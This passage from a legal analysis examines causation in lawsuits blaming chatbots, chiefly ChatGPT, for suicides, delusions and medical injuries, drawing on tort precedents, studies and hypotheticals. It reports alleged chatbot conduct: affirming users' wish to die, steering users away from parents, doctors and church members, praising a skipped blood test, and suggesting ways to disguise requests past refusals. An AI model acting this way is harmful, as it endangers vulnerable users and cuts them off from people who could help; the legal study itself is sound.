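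The model's referrals to help support OpenAI in two ways. They are evidence that the company took care, and they suggest that one more warning would have changed nothing, since Adam had apparently carried on after a hundred. But the family's main complaint is that OpenAI had instructed the model to stay in such conversations, so the jury would have to compare what happened with a firm refusal. The referrals are poor evidence of how Adam would have reacted to a refusal, because a reply that recommends a crisis line and then continues the same discussion may have a very different effect from one that ends it.

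The defence based on the terms of use is the closest to a true intervening-act argument, because it treats the user's own wrongful use as the cause. Under California's model jury instruction on product misuse, the defendant must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. A distressed teenager talking to a chatbot about suicide does not seem extraordinary, and OpenAI probably foresaw such use, since it wrote rules against it.

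The alleged facts make the defence even harder to sustain. According to Edelson PC, ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16, and OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If OpenAI had this information and continued to serve him, it would struggle to argue that his use was unauthorised in a sense that matters to causation. The contract also may not bind a child. Garcia disclaimed any agreement her son had made with Character Technologies, on the ground that he was a minor.

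The terms could still count towards comparative fault, especially if an adult user had deliberately disguised a request to get past a refusal. A jury might then reduce the damages without finding a break in the chain of causation. But the disguise would help OpenAI less if users commonly used it and the model had suggested it.

### The coordinated California cases

California allows one judge to manage similar lawsuits from different counties. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026, JCCP 5431), Judge Stephen Murphy ordered this on 3 February 2026 for 12 suits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and the claimant in a suit over a killing opposed it. Murphy suspended all challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over, which is one reason the early months produced no ruling on causation.

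The suits allege reinforced delusions and psychological deterioration as well as suicide, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight suits in the original request concern deaths. The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Most were adults, although the best-known case concerns a child.

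*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman by December 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four that arrived in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy tutor, introduced dark existential ideas unprompted and kept talking after he expressed suicidal thoughts.

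Coordination lets the families share documents and expert witnesses on how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o, but their claims remain separate. Even if Schulman or a jury found the design defective, each family would still have to prove what that defect did to the person in its case.

The parties also dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. A California state court took that view of social media platforms in an earlier group of cases, but let the young users' negligence claims continue. If Schulman did the same, the families would have to prove carelessness, but what they must prove about causation would barely change.

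Four of the original eight suits use *negligence per se*, under which breaking a safety statute can establish carelessness, but a claimant who proves a violation must still prove that it caused the death. The families' petition cites California's offences of involuntary manslaughter and of aiding or encouraging suicide. The second requires deliberate conduct, much as the English offence requires intention.

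A federal judge has allowed a separate suit over a murder-suicide to continue, but OpenAI had objected only that the suit duplicated a state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The eight state attorneys general who sued in October 2026 mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. A state can usually win such a claim without proving that the product caused a particular death, so those suits may end without resolving the hardest question for the families, which is whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

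### How much of a cause is enough

California juries decide causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm. The state's model instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), the California Supreme Court preferred "substantial factor" to the older phrase "proximate cause" because it thought the older phrase confused jurors.

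In most cases, the substantial-factor test includes the but-for test, although it sounds easier to satisfy. Judges normally instruct jurors that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. An exception applies to independent causes that are each sufficient to produce the harm, such as two fires that reach the same house. A family could invoke the exception if the user's illness and the chatbot's encouragement would each have been enough alone to cause the suicide. More often, the encouragement will have had its effect through the illness, and the family will have to show that the suicide would not have occurred without it.

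Families may also look to asbestos litigation, which raises a somewhat similar problem of proof. A worker with cancer cannot identify which company's fibres caused the tumour, and nobody can say which of a user's many messages mattered. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that it is enough to prove that exposure to a defendant's product substantially contributed to the risk of developing the disease.

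The comparison has a serious weakness. In the asbestos cases, scientists had already established *general causation*, meaning that the fibres can cause cancer. The parties disputed only *specific causation*, meaning whether the fibres had caused a particular person's disease. In the chatbot suits, both are in dispute. Another difference is that the asbestos rule exists because several companies' fibres mix in one person's lungs, whereas most of these families are suing over one product.

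### Proving that a conversation changed a decision

Most suicides leave little record of what the person was thinking in the last weeks, but a chatbot user may leave thousands of dated messages. These can show when suicidal thoughts first appeared, whether the user was looking for reasons to live, and how soon a change of plan followed a particular reply. If a user writes that they feel calmer and will talk to a parent, then drops that plan after the chatbot's next reply, the messages are unusually direct evidence about causation.

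The totals are much less informative. In the Raine complaint, ChatGPT's messages mention suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam's do. But chatbots write long replies, and a message that recommends a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. Some of the 1,275 mentions may come from the same messages that OpenAI counts among its 100 referrals. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the father in the Habib family counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. His count shows how persistent the theme was, but not how it affected his son.

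The Raine complaint shows how hard it is to infer cause from the order of events. In February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and instead told the model to take extra care. Adam Raine's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. His family treats the rule change as a cause of the increase.

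However, a teenager whose condition was worsening for other reasons might also have talked to a chatbot more often and about darker subjects. The complaint itself dates the first discussions of suicide methods to January, before the February change. OpenAI had already replaced outright refusal with continued conversation in May 2024, months before Adam became a regular user, so his records contain no period under the old rule. To separate the two explanations, an expert would want to compare other users with similar histories before and after February, using data that only OpenAI has.

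If OpenAI has kept the model and its settings, experts could also restore the old refusal rule, feed in Adam's messages and record the replies. They would have to repeat the test many times because the model can answer the same message differently each time. If the safer version refused in 95 of 100 runs, for example, that would be good evidence of what ChatGPT would have written under the old rule.

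The experiment would not establish what Adam would have done after the first refusal. He would have typed something different, so the rest of the real conversation could no longer supply his messages. He might have gone to his mother, closed the app and waited, or found another source. The experiment can replace only the chatbot, so an expert has to judge how Adam would have responded.

In a *psychological autopsy*, psychiatrists reconstruct a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews with people who knew them. Chat logs make this method more reliable by adding the person's own words. But the logs may also mislead, because people perform for an audience, and some users write fiction or exaggerate to get a stronger reply. School records, sleep data from a phone and messages to friends can show whether the despair in the log extended to the rest of the user's life.

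Opposing lawyers will try to keep such opinions from the jury. *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) requires California judges to exclude expert opinion that rests on speculation. An expert has a reasonable chance of being allowed to testify that months of isolating conversation probably aggravated a documented depression. The chance is much lower for testimony that a different sentence on a certain night would have saved the user, unless the log contains something like Adam's wish for someone to stop him.

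A plaintiff's prior illness makes causation harder to prove but does not decide the question. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. OpenAI can answer that mania and suicide attempts are known features of his condition. But experts can also use his medical history to compare this episode with earlier ones. If he had several earlier episodes without a suicide attempt, and the one involving the chatbot was longer and more severe, that pattern would support his claim. He can also testify about his own reasoning, which a bereaved family cannot do for the person who died, although a jury may discount his testimony because he stands to gain from it.

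Causation may be easiest to prove where the defendant failed to warn someone other than the user. Setzer's parents had already taken him to a therapist and confiscated his phone, so a jury could readily believe they would have acted on a warning about the app. The therapist might also have given different advice. The defence would point out that Setzer found the phone within five days. But if his parents had known that the danger lay in one app, they could have deleted his account as well as hiding the phone.

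### What the studies can add

Lawyers in toxic-substance cases often use population studies to estimate the chance that an exposure caused one person's illness. If R₁ is the risk among exposed people and R₀ the risk among similar people without the exposure, the share of exposed cases due to the exposure is (R₁ − R₀) / R₁. Suppose that 3 in 10,000 heavy chatbot users attempt suicide in a year, compared with 2 in 10,000 similar people who do not use chatbots. The share is one third, below the civil standard of more likely than not. If the figure for heavy users were 5 in 10,000, the share would be three fifths. Exposure has to more than double the risk before the statistics alone satisfy the standard.

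No published study appears to provide such figures for chatbots and suicide. Fang and colleagues came closest to an experiment on prolonged use in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialized less with others. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot and did not measure suicide.

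In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the highest-risk group, but none of the three chatbots reliably distinguished between intermediate levels of risk. The researchers asked each question on its own, without the months of conversation that the families describe. The Raine complaint cites OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one message, and 73.5 per cent in longer exchanges.

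*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user became steadily more delusional. In about 40 per cent of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested help or otherwise intervened for safety. Such results can help prove that a design was defective, but they cannot show that the replies made anyone more ill, because the user was simulated.

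Evidence from patients is more limited. Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 people in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The number is probably too low, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots. It also depends on the opinion of whoever wrote the notes. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not test whether those patients would have deteriorated anyway.

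Together, these studies make it plausible that chatbots can aggravate suicidal or delusional thinking, but they do not show how often this happens. A study that found no average effect would not clear the companies either. If chatbots talked 50 people out of suicide and led 50 others into it, the overall suicide rate would not change, but the families of those who died would still have good claims. For now, a case will depend mainly on the individual user's records, with the studies as supporting evidence.

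### The encouraged suicide with an adult and with a child

Suppose the user in the encouraged suicide is a man of 40 who has had severe depression for ten years and has attempted suicide twice. He talks to a chatbot for a week. It affirms his wish to die without telling him anything he did not know, and he never expresses doubt. His family would probably lose on factual cause, because the log shows that he had formed the intention before the first message, and his history could fully explain his death without the chatbot.

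Even if the family passed that stage, they would face the traditional American rule against liability for suicide. The week of conversation did not cause his illness, and he was not in anyone's custody. They could argue, as Garcia did, that the company created a danger through a defective product, but the company would reply that he had made his own decision.

The result could be different for another adult. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the suit over Zane Shamblin, who was 23. His parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness as well as his suicide. If a user like him had been well beforehand, had talked to the chatbot for many hours a day, and had developed a depression that doctors or friends noticed at the time, the family could rely on the exception for illnesses the defendant caused. In England, they could cite *Corr* in support.

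Now suppose the user is a girl of 14 whose parents knew nothing about the conversations. She had been anxious for a year but had never attempted suicide. The chatbot has her age stored in memory, and its replies affirm her wish to die and discourage her from telling her mother. The family can prove factual cause by showing either that the encouragement changed what she did or that a warning or an alert would have changed what her parents did. Her parents' earlier conduct, such as arranging counselling or limiting her screen time, would support the second argument.

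Her age also weakens the argument that she made a free and informed choice, and a company that knew her age could hardly call her reaction unforeseeable. A breach of the terms of use would carry little weight against a child whom the company continued to serve. On these facts a jury could properly find the chain of causation unbroken, and judges should be reluctant to decide the question themselves.

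A user's youth does not always make up for missing proof of causation. The company might well defeat the claim on factual cause if the same girl had attempted suicide a month before she opened the app, had parents who already knew and were watching her closely, and had exchanged only a few messages with the chatbot. An adult with a clear record of decline and hesitation would then have the stronger case.

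## Acting on a chatbot's wrong advice

Many people ask a chatbot whether a symptom matters or how much medicine to take, and follow the answer because they believe it, not because they are frightened or in despair. If the answer is wrong and they are injured, the company will argue that a sensible person would have checked it. Civil courts sometimes reject a claim because the claimant behaved unreasonably, but they can also allow the claim and reduce the damages.

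### A choice without the facts

The user in the wrong-dose example does not make an informed choice because, like the weak swimmer who was falsely promised help, they do not know how dangerous the act is. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), a dealer labelled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as dandelion extract. The jar passed through other sellers to a woman who deliberately took some as medicine, not knowing it was poison, and became seriously ill. New York's highest court upheld her award against the dealer.

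Some users follow a chatbot's wrong answer even though they know the danger. For example, a user might read the correct dose on the packet, see that the chatbot's figure is double, and take the larger amount anyway to fall asleep sooner. In that case, the chatbot's answer may not even be a factual cause of the injury.

A user who carelessly doesn't check the packet still acts on a false belief, even though the truth was easy to find. Because the user's choice was uninformed, the company has to argue that failing to check was unreasonable enough to break the chain of causation.

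### Two men with injured legs

*McKew v Holland and Hannan and Cubitts* (1969) was a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords. Mr McKew's left leg sometimes gave way after an accident at work for which his employers were liable. He started down a steep staircase with no handrail, and the leg gave way. He jumped to land on his feet and badly fractured an ankle.

The employers did not have to pay for the ankle. Lord Reid said that a man with such a leg "must act reasonably and carefully". If McKew had taken care and fallen anyway, his employers would have been liable for that injury too. But he knew about the leg and could see the stairs, and he could have gone down slowly or waited for help. Lord Reid did not blame him for the jump, because McKew had only a fraction of a second to decide. He blamed him for the way he set off down the stairs, because McKew had time to think about that. Someone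 who reads a chatbot's answer at home also has time to think before acting on it.

Lord Reid also refused to make the result depend on foreseeability, because unreasonable behaviour is often easy to foresee. Evidence that many users follow a chatbot's medical answers without checking them would therefore help prove that the company was careless but, as under *Kennedy*, would not by itself keep the chain of causation intact. McKew's lawyers argued that a wrongdoer must take a victim's intelligence as he finds it, just as he must take a thin skull. Nothing suggested that McKew was unusually stupid, so Lord Reid left open how the rule applies to an unusually gullible claimant.

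The claimant in *Spencer v Wincanton Holdings Ltd (Wincanton Logistics Ltd)* (2009) had lost a leg after an accident at work. He later got out to fill his car at a petrol station without his artificial leg or sticks. He tripped, injured his other leg and ended up in a wheelchair. Thompsons' *When does a risky act break the chain of causation* quotes the trial judge, who described filling the car as an everyday task that Spencer had done several times without incident and said he had not been "McKew unreasonable". The judge made the employer pay for the second injury as well, less a third for Spencer's own carelessness, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

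Lord Justice Sedley observed that "unreasonable" can mean anything from irrational to slightly unwise. He thought the chain of causation breaks when it would be unfair to hold the defendant liable any longer, including when the claimant has "in substance" brought about the further injury. Solicitors Journal's *What constitutes a novus actus interveniens?* explains that he regarded the extent of liability as a value judgment.

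The facts of the two cases are more alike than the results suggest. Each man knew that he was unsteady and went ahead without help. The staircase was more obviously dangerous than the petrol station, but a judge could easily have taken a third off McKew's damages instead of rejecting that part of his claim.

Two cases about trapped people are just as hard to distinguish. In *Sayers v Harlow UDC* (1958), a woman locked in a public toilet by a faulty door tried to climb out, put her weight on the toilet-roll holder and fell. She recovered three quarters of her damages. In 2018 the Court of Appeal considered the case of a holidaymaker trapped on a hotel balcony by a faulty lock. He fell when a ledge gave way as he tried to cross to the next balcony, and he recovered nothing. Devereux Chambers' report of the case, *Clay v TUI UK Ltd* (2018), notes that the trial judge had treated causation as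 a question of fact. Appeal courts are slow to disturb findings of fact, so much will depend on the judge who hears the evidence about a chatbot user.

However, neither McKew nor Spencer was following his employer's advice. If McKew's employers had sent a physiotherapist who wrongly told him that he could take stairs at normal speed, they could hardly have blamed him for doing so. A chatbot that recommends a dose is like that physiotherapist. The company's best reply is that people should trust a chatbot less than a physiotherapist. That may be true, but it concerns how much the user was to blame. If the company had a duty to prevent dangerous answers, the reasoning in *Reeves* also applies, because a user who takes the recommended dose does what the duty was meant to prevent.

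### Dividing the damages

Until 1945, English law generally gave nothing to a claimant whose own carelessness had contributed to the injury. Judges softened this rule by the way they decided causation. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man left his donkey on a road with its front feet tied together, and a wagon ran it over. The owner won because the driver could have avoided the animal with ordinary care. Later courts often asked who had the last opportunity to prevent an accident and treated that person as its only cause.

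The Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 ended the need for this. A court now reduces the damages by whatever it thinks "just and equitable" given the claimant's share of responsibility, which depends on how much the claimant's conduct contributed to the injury and how blameworthy it was. A claimant's carelessness can contribute to the injury without causing the accident, as when a passenger who isn't wearing a seat belt suffers worse injuries in a crash that was entirely the driver's fault.

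A judge reduces the damages by the claimant's percentage share of the blame. If a user's injuries would justify full damages of £1,000,000 and the judge finds the user 30 per cent to blame for following a chatbot's advice, the award is £700,000. If the judge instead finds that the user's conduct broke the chain of causation, the user gets nothing.

American states differ. California uses *pure* comparative fault, under which even a claimant who is 90 per cent to blame recovers the remaining tenth. Many other states use a *modified* rule that bars claimants who are more than half to blame, and some also bar those who are exactly half to blame. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still generally reject a negligence claim if the claimant was careless at all. For the same loss of 1,000,000, in pounds or dollars, the awards would be:

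| User's share of the blame | England or California | State that bars claimants more than half to blame |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 51% | 490,000 | 0 |
| 80% | 200,000 | 0 |

Under the modified comparative fault rule, a user with $1 million in damages recovers $500,000 if found 50 percent at fault, but nothing if found 51 percent at fault. In a state with this rule, a company can defeat the claim by persuading the jury that the user was mostly to blame, without proving a break in the chain of causation.

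A judge who can divide the loss has less reason to find that the chain of causation was broken. Sedley argued this way in *Spencer*, reasoning that the one-third reduction was itself a sign that Spencer had not been reckless and that it was fair to keep the employer liable. The argument is slightly circular, because the trial judge could divide the blame only after deciding that the chain was intact. But it shows how a judge who thinks a claimant one-third to blame can reflect that view by reducing the damages. Deka Chambers' *Motorist in breach of his duty of care leads to claimant's injuries* (2016) describes a later case in which a man's own car rolled down a slope and injured him after another motorist's negligence. He could have prevented this by securing the car. The judge followed *Spencer*, treated his carelessness as secondary to the motorist's, and reduced the damages.

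Courts have less need for the doctrine of intervening acts when they can reduce damages for a claimant's own fault, but they still need it. Some claimants behave so strangely that even a tenth of the damages would seem too much. The Lords decided *McKew* 24 years after the 1945 Act and could have upheld a reduced award, but they held that the claimant's own act broke the chain of causation. The US Supreme Court kept superseding cause alongside comparative fault in the *Exxon Houston* case.

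The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects English courts to divide the loss in AI cases. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the taskforce added a section on contributory negligence to its final statement. In the taskforce's example, a person uses AI to plan a drive and follows the route despite knowing that it involves significant hazards and that a safer route exists. The taskforce thinks a court would probably reduce the damages. Because the driver knows about the hazards, a strict application of *Kennedy* might defeat the claim entirely. The statement does not bind judges, but it suggests that English civil lawyers would prefer reducing the damages to rejecting the claim, even where the user's choice was fairly well informed.

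### What a disclaimer can do

An OpenAI spokesman responded to complaints about medical advice by saying that "ChatGPT is not a doctor", in a statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026). The legal effect of such a disclaimer depends on the company's purpose in using it.

A disclaimer will not usually exclude liability for physical injury. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot use a contract term or notice to escape liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. A consumer also does not accept the risk merely by agreeing to the term or notice or knowing about it. The American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability likewise does not let sellers of new products use disclaimers to defeat valid claims for personal injury.

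A disclaimer can count as a warning, which may help show that the company took reasonable care, and a user who ignored it may bear more of the blame. Its weight depends on how specific it is. A user who reads at the bottom of every screen that the chatbot can make mistakes knows that some answers are wrong, but not which ones. If the chatbot then gives an exact dose in a confident tone, the user has little reason to doubt that particular figure. A user who reads that the dose exceeds the usual maximum, and that they should call a pharmacist before taking anything, makes a much more informed choice if they carry on.

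Companies also weaken their disclaimers by inviting people to rely on the product. In January 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a version for health questions. Hansen, in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, cites a survey in which 52 per cent of Americans had used AI to check their symptoms. A third of those said they would skip or delay medical care if the AI told them it was unnecessary. People do not always act as they say they will, but if close to a third did, a court would struggle to call such reliance irrational.

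In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered a user's failure to check a chatbot's answer. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling, although another page of the same website gave the correct rule. The tribunal held that he had reasonably relied on the answer and did not have to check one part of the site against another. The claim was a small one over a fare, and most people would take more care over a medicine than a refund. The passenger could also check only with the airline, whereas a patient usually has a packet, a leaflet and a pharmacist to consult.

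### The mushroom guide

People who sue after following wrong advice can lose for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to judge which were safe. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought copies from a British publisher and distributed them but had not written or edited the book.

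The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claims without deciding whether eating the mushrooms had broken the chain of causation. It held that strict product liability covers physical objects, not the ideas in a book. The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its authors are right. The readers argued that Putnam should at least have printed a warning, but the court rejected this because Putnam would have had to investigate the book's contents to know what to warn about. The court feared that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas.

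An AI company will want to be treated like the publisher Putnam. The comparison is weak on one central point, because Putnam distributed someone else's writing, whereas a developer builds and tests the system that composes the answer. The injured user therefore has no separate author to sue. The Ninth Circuit also distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A dosage calculator fits that description well, but a general chatbot that discusses both philosophy and medication is harder to classify.

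If a court follows *Winter*, how careful the user was does not matter. The mushroom pickers in that case would have lost even if they had compared every specimen with the book's photographs.

### The pastor and the patient

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He alleges that in 2025 he asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, about dizziness and changes in his blood pressure. Over hundreds of messages, it allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and said his condition would become urgent only after eight to ten episodes. That July he nearly died from a blood clot that blocked an artery in his lung. According to Hansen, Winters alleges that one of the doctors who treated him blamed the clot on his lack of movement.

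Winters could therefore argue factual cause in two ways. Resting may have produced the clot, or the reassurance may have delayed treatment that would have prevented the emergency. The second argument requires evidence that he would otherwise have seen a doctor, and that the doctor would have recognised the problem in time.

The pastor's own conduct will be a major issue. By his account, the symptoms lasted six weeks. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over ChatGPT health advice that nearly killed pastor* reports that he told ChatGPT people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital. OpenAI can argue that he ignored an obvious and repeated warning from people who could see him. But ChatGPT allegedly replied that most people, including well-meaning church members, did not understand. If so, ChatGPT helped to undermine the warning, and OpenAI could not easily blame him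 for disregarding it.

Winters alleges that ChatGPT never displayed a medical disclaimer and, apart from one early conversation, never told him to see a doctor. OpenAI says GPT-4o had safeguards that encouraged users to seek professional help. The messages should show who is right. On the alleged facts, a court seems more likely to reduce damages than to find that his actions broke the chain of causation. His share of the blame could matter more if the court applied Florida law, which since 2023 has generally barred negligence claimants who are more than half to blame, a limit California doesn't have.

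The second suit concerns Bowen Wan, who was 31 and had epilepsy. Her parents sued in San Francisco on 27 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). They allege that she worried her medicine was affecting her speech before job interviews, and that GPT-4o gave her a plan to stop taking it over about 25 days. ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

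The family's stronger argument may be that she should not have stopped the drug without her doctor, and that ChatGPT discouraged the one conversation likely to have prevented it. The speed of the plan may be a weaker point, because the drug's official US label calls for a gradual reduction over at least two weeks, and OpenAI can say that 25 days was within that guidance. On factual cause, OpenAI can point out that people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine. But a test after her death found 0.64 micrograms of the drug per millilitre of blood, far below the laboratory's stated range of 3 to 14.

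Hiding a change in treatment from a doctor would normally count heavily against a patient. If ChatGPT recommended hiding it, however, she was again following the advice the family says was defective. She also knew she was stopping an epilepsy drug, so OpenAI may argue that she understood the danger. The court would have to decide whether the conversations had led her to think the plan was medically safe.

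OpenAI told *The New York Times* that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. It responded similarly to a third suit, which Leila Turner-Scott brought over her son Sam's overdose (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). Withdrawing a model may protect later users, but it doesn't change what caused an earlier injury. OpenAI could also argue misuse, as it did in *Raine*, but asking about symptoms and medicines is an ordinary use of a chatbot. No court appears to have decided any of these claims.

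### The wrong dose, from plausible to absurd

Suppose that in the wrong-dose example the correct dose is two tablets a day, and the user suffers injuries valued at £1,000,000. Suppose also that the company was at fault for the chatbot's answer and that the right answer would have prevented the injuries.

In the mildest version, the user has lost the packet and describes the medicine accurately, and the chatbot gives a dose of three tablets, which looks ordinary. A pharmacist would have known it was wrong, but few people call one when they have no reason for doubt. The user's choice was uninformed and their reliance on the chatbot was reasonable, so they should recover all or nearly all of the £1,000,000.

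Suppose instead that the chatbot gives a dose of six, three times the correct dose, which is printed on a packet in the user's kitchen drawer. Someone who does not know the medicine may not find six strange, but checking would have taken a minute and the possible harm was serious. This resembles *Spencer*, and a 30 per cent reduction in damages would be easy to defend. If the user did check and the chatbot replied that the packet was out of date, the reduction should be smaller, because the user took a sensible precaution and the company's product defeated it.

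In the most extreme case, the chatbot's answer is to take 60 tablets at once. The user is a healthy adult holding a packet with a stated limit of two a day. They would have realised something was wrong with a moment's thought, which is close to the reason McKew lost. A judge could find the chain of causation broken. A judge who gave more weight to the company's own product having supplied the number might instead reduce the damages by 80 per cent and award £200,000. In an American state that bars claimants who are more than half to blame, the user would get nothing either way.

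The user's knowledge and abilities can change these results. A nurse who recognises that six tablets is too many and takes them anyway has made an informed choice, and would probably recover nothing. An 82-year-old whose illness has left him confused may see nothing wrong with even 60 tablets. A company that sold the chatbot as a medication assistant for elderly patients would find it hard to argue that he should have known better.

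## When the user harms someone else

The neighbour whom the deluded user attacked never used the chatbot and did nothing careless, so no court could reduce the damages for the neighbour's own fault. The neighbour's claim is still harder to win than a user's would be, because judges find a break in the chain of causation more readily after a third party's crime, such as this attack, than after anything a victim does.

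### Why a crime usually breaks the chain

One reason is the rule that a third party's free, deliberate and informed act relieves the defendant of liability, even if the act was foreseeable. Another is that making the defendant pay can seem unfair when the third party is much more at fault, as a robber is compared with the shop that carelessly sold him a crowbar. A third is that neither English nor American law imposes a general duty to stop other people from committing crimes.

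A break in the chain of causation often leaves this kind of victim uncompensated. The neighbour would have an excellent claim against the attacker, but attackers often cannot pay because they are in prison, penniless or dead.

A court that finds the chain of causation unbroken can still take account of the attacker's guilt. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), an assailant attacked a customer in the car park of a California bar. The jury put 75 per cent of the blame on the assailant, 20 per cent on the bar for poor security and 5 per cent on the customer. California makes each defendant liable for all of the economic loss, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of non-economic loss, such as pain. If the neighbour lost $400,000 in earnings and medical costs and a jury valued the pain at $600,000, a company that was 20 per cent to blame would pay all $400,000 of the economic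 loss and 20 per cent of the $600,000, a total of $520,000. In England it would have to pay the full $1 million and could then try to recover a contribution from the attacker.

### A hostage, an island and a radio contest

In *Pagett*, the hostage case, a police officer fired the fatal shot. The jury acquitted Pagett of murder but convicted him of manslaughter, and he argued on appeal that the police had caused the girl's death. Lord Justice Robert Goff rejected the argument. The officers had fired in reasonable self-defence and in the course of their duty, so their decision was not free in Hart and Honoré's sense. Only Pagett had committed a crime, so the case is not a true exception for criminal third parties. It does establish that a defendant can cause a death even when someone else deliberately fires the fatal shot.

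In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven boys from a borstal, a prison for young offenders, were working on an island in Poole Harbour under three officers. The boys took one yacht to escape and damaged another, whose owner said the officers had gone to bed and left them unsupervised. The House of Lords had to decide only whether the Home Office could owe the owner a duty of care, and held by four to one that it could. Lord Reid said that a later human act breaks the chain of causation unless it was at least "something very likely to happen", and that a foreseeable possibility was not enough. The boys' actions easily met his standard, since they were on an island and the obvious way off was by boat.

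The officers also had legal control over the boys, which few defendants have over anyone. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), intruders had started a fire in a disused cinema. Goff, by then in the House of Lords, listed other situations in which a defendant can be liable for harm caused by someone else. In one, the defendant creates a source of danger that others may set off. His example was a man who stores a large quantity of fireworks in an unlocked shed, where trespassing boys light them. Littlewoods was not liable, because an empty cinema is not unusually dangerous and the company had not known about the intruders.

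The American version is in two sections of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under section 448, a third party's intentional tort or crime is a superseding cause even if the defendant's carelessness gave that person the opportunity. This does not apply if the defendant realised, or should have realised, that the opportunity might arise and that someone might take it. Under section 449, if the likelihood of the third party's act is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless, the act does not relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is a crime. The same reasoning explains the decorator's liability for the thief, and it applies what the later Restatement calls the scope of the risk.

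In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the defendant's broadcasts helped produce the dangerous behaviour. A Los Angeles radio station with a large teenage audience sent a disc jockey around the area in a red car and broadcast clues to where he was heading. The first listener to reach him could win cash. Two teenagers in separate cars chased him at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another motorist, Ronald Weirum, off the road, killing him. One teenager stopped to report the accident, while the other drove on, found the disc jockey and collected a prize.

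The California Supreme Court upheld a $300,000 verdict against the station. The teenagers' reckless driving was the hazard that made the contest careless, so it did not relieve the station of liability. The family did not need to prove a special relationship because the station had created the danger. The court also rejected a free-speech defence, holding that the US Constitution does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

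### The closest precedent for a confirmed delusion

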